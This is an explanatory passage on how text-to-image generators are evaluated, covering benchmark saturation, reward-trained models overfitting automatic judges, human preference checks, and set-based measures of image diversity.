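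A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between strong generators because they all score well on it. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored 11 commercial systems with the same judge on two sets of prompts. Scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 on the older benchmark DPG-Bench, and from 0.52 to 0.86 on 310 long, complicated prompts from Arena users. The ranking on the Arena prompts also differed from users' overall preferences. Recraft V4 came fourth for faithfulness to the prompt but 29th on Arena, which is one reason to ask about prompt match separately from overall preference.

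Testing with a measure that was not used as a reward is safer, but it can fail if the measure favors the same qualities as the reward. *Pref-GRPO* compares versions of FLUX.1-dev trained on different rewards. Its own method compares images in pairs within each group and uses each image's share of wins as the reward. None of the versions in the paper's table was trained on PickScore, ImageReward or the aesthetic score.

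| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Share of pairwise wins | 69.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPSv2 improved all three outside quality scores, but the researchers describe the resulting images as oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward also improved all three, but the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. A problem with HPSv2 showed up only in the UniGenBench score, which did not reflect the problem with UnifiedReward. The pairwise method's higher quality scores are therefore weak evidence that its images look better, and the study did not have people compare the four generators.

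UniGenBench may also somewhat overstate the pairwise method's lead. The method's 5,000 training prompts did not overlap with the benchmark's 600 test prompts, but the same automated procedure wrote both sets. The method led UnifiedReward by 5.8 points on UniGenBench, 3.3 on GenEval and 1.7 on T2I-CompBench. The scales differ, so the larger lead on UniGenBench does not prove that training on similar prompts helped, but GenEval and T2I-CompBench are fairer tests.

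High scores on training benchmarks do not ensure that people will like the results on ordinary prompts. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with the mixture of rewards published with DiffusionNFT, which includes GenEval, text rendering, PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP score. On Arena prompts, the trained model won only 29.0% of comparisons with the base model when Gemini was the judge and 39.6% when GPT-5.4 was. The experiment does not show which reward caused the decline.

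As a precaution, evaluators can add a judge from a different model family. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports scores from both GenEval 2's official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. If only the official score rises, the generator has probably learned that judge's weaknesses. InternVL3.5-38B also answers four yes/no questions about unrequested visual styles, to catch changes that a prompt-matching test would miss.

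Even so, people should check the most important comparisons. *Arena-T2I Hard* reports 1,899 blind votes comparing its version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with other generators. This version, trained with PickScore and a faithfulness checklist, won 64.1% of the votes, and people and the automatic judge agreed on the winner of every comparison. But the total depends on the choice of opponents. The generator won 95.5% of votes against a version trained on ImageReward and 55.9% against the base model. With about 300 votes, the latter result is only just distinguishable from a tie.

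### How a developer checks its own benchmark

Companies that make image generators also build their own evaluations. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen-Image generators, uses a judge trained on more than 130,000 images with expert labels. Eighty annotators from art academies labeled the images without knowing which generator had made them, and at least three people reviewed each image. To validate the judge, senior experts rated images from several generators on a scale from 1 to 10. The developers report that the experts' ranking of the generators agreed strongly with the judge's for both Chinese and English prompts.

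This labelling procedure is more careful than those in most academic studies. But agreement on rankings is easier than agreement on single images, as ImageReward's results showed. A company that compares its product with its rivals' also has a stake in which prompts and criteria are used, so outsiders would need to repeat the comparison with other raters.

Such rankings do not isolate the effect of alignment either, because a new generator may beat a rival through better training data or a larger network. Only a comparison between the generator and its own base model, like the one for FLUX.2-dev, measures this effect.

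### Sets of images and lost diversity

The automatic judges in these tests compare one image from each generator, so they can't detect a generator that makes nearly the same image every time. Suppose each image from the base model has a 50% chance of suiting a user, and the images vary independently. If the user asks for four, at least one will be suitable 94% of the time. A tuned generator whose images suit 60% of users but never vary satisfies only 60%, however many images it makes. The tuned generator would still do better in a test with one image per prompt.

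Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, had people compare sets of eight images. Raters chose which designer's sketches they would show to colleagues who were picking an image for a presentation, so variety could count in a set's favour. With 1,500 prompts, three pairs of generators and three raters per comparison, the study collected 13,500 judgements.

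They then looked for automatic measures that agree with these choices. One measure assumes that a viewer looks at the images in turn and may stop after any of them:

set score = sum over images of relevance × novelty × 0.9^(i − 1)

Here i is the image's position in the viewing order. Relevance is the image's similarity to an example that suits the prompt. Novelty is 1 minus the image's highest similarity to any image the viewer has already seen, so an exact duplicate adds nothing to the score.

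The study tested the measures on prompts where all three raters agreed. Diversity alone did not agree significantly with people's choices, which makes sense because eight varied images can all be wrong. On prompts from real users, adding novelty to relevance raised agreement from 56.9% to 58.5% for one pair of generators and from 60.2% to 60.7% for another. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. With long image descriptions as prompts, adding novelty lowered agreement for the second pair from 64.1% to 58.8%. These results only weakly support measuring relevance and diversity together, and an automatic set score can't yet replace human comparisons of sets.

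Those comparisons need many raters because people often disagree. All three raters preferred the same set of images, or all called a tie, for 63.5% of short photo captions but only 45.8% of real users' prompts. Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that raters disagree more on users' prompts because these more often ask for a particular mood or style.
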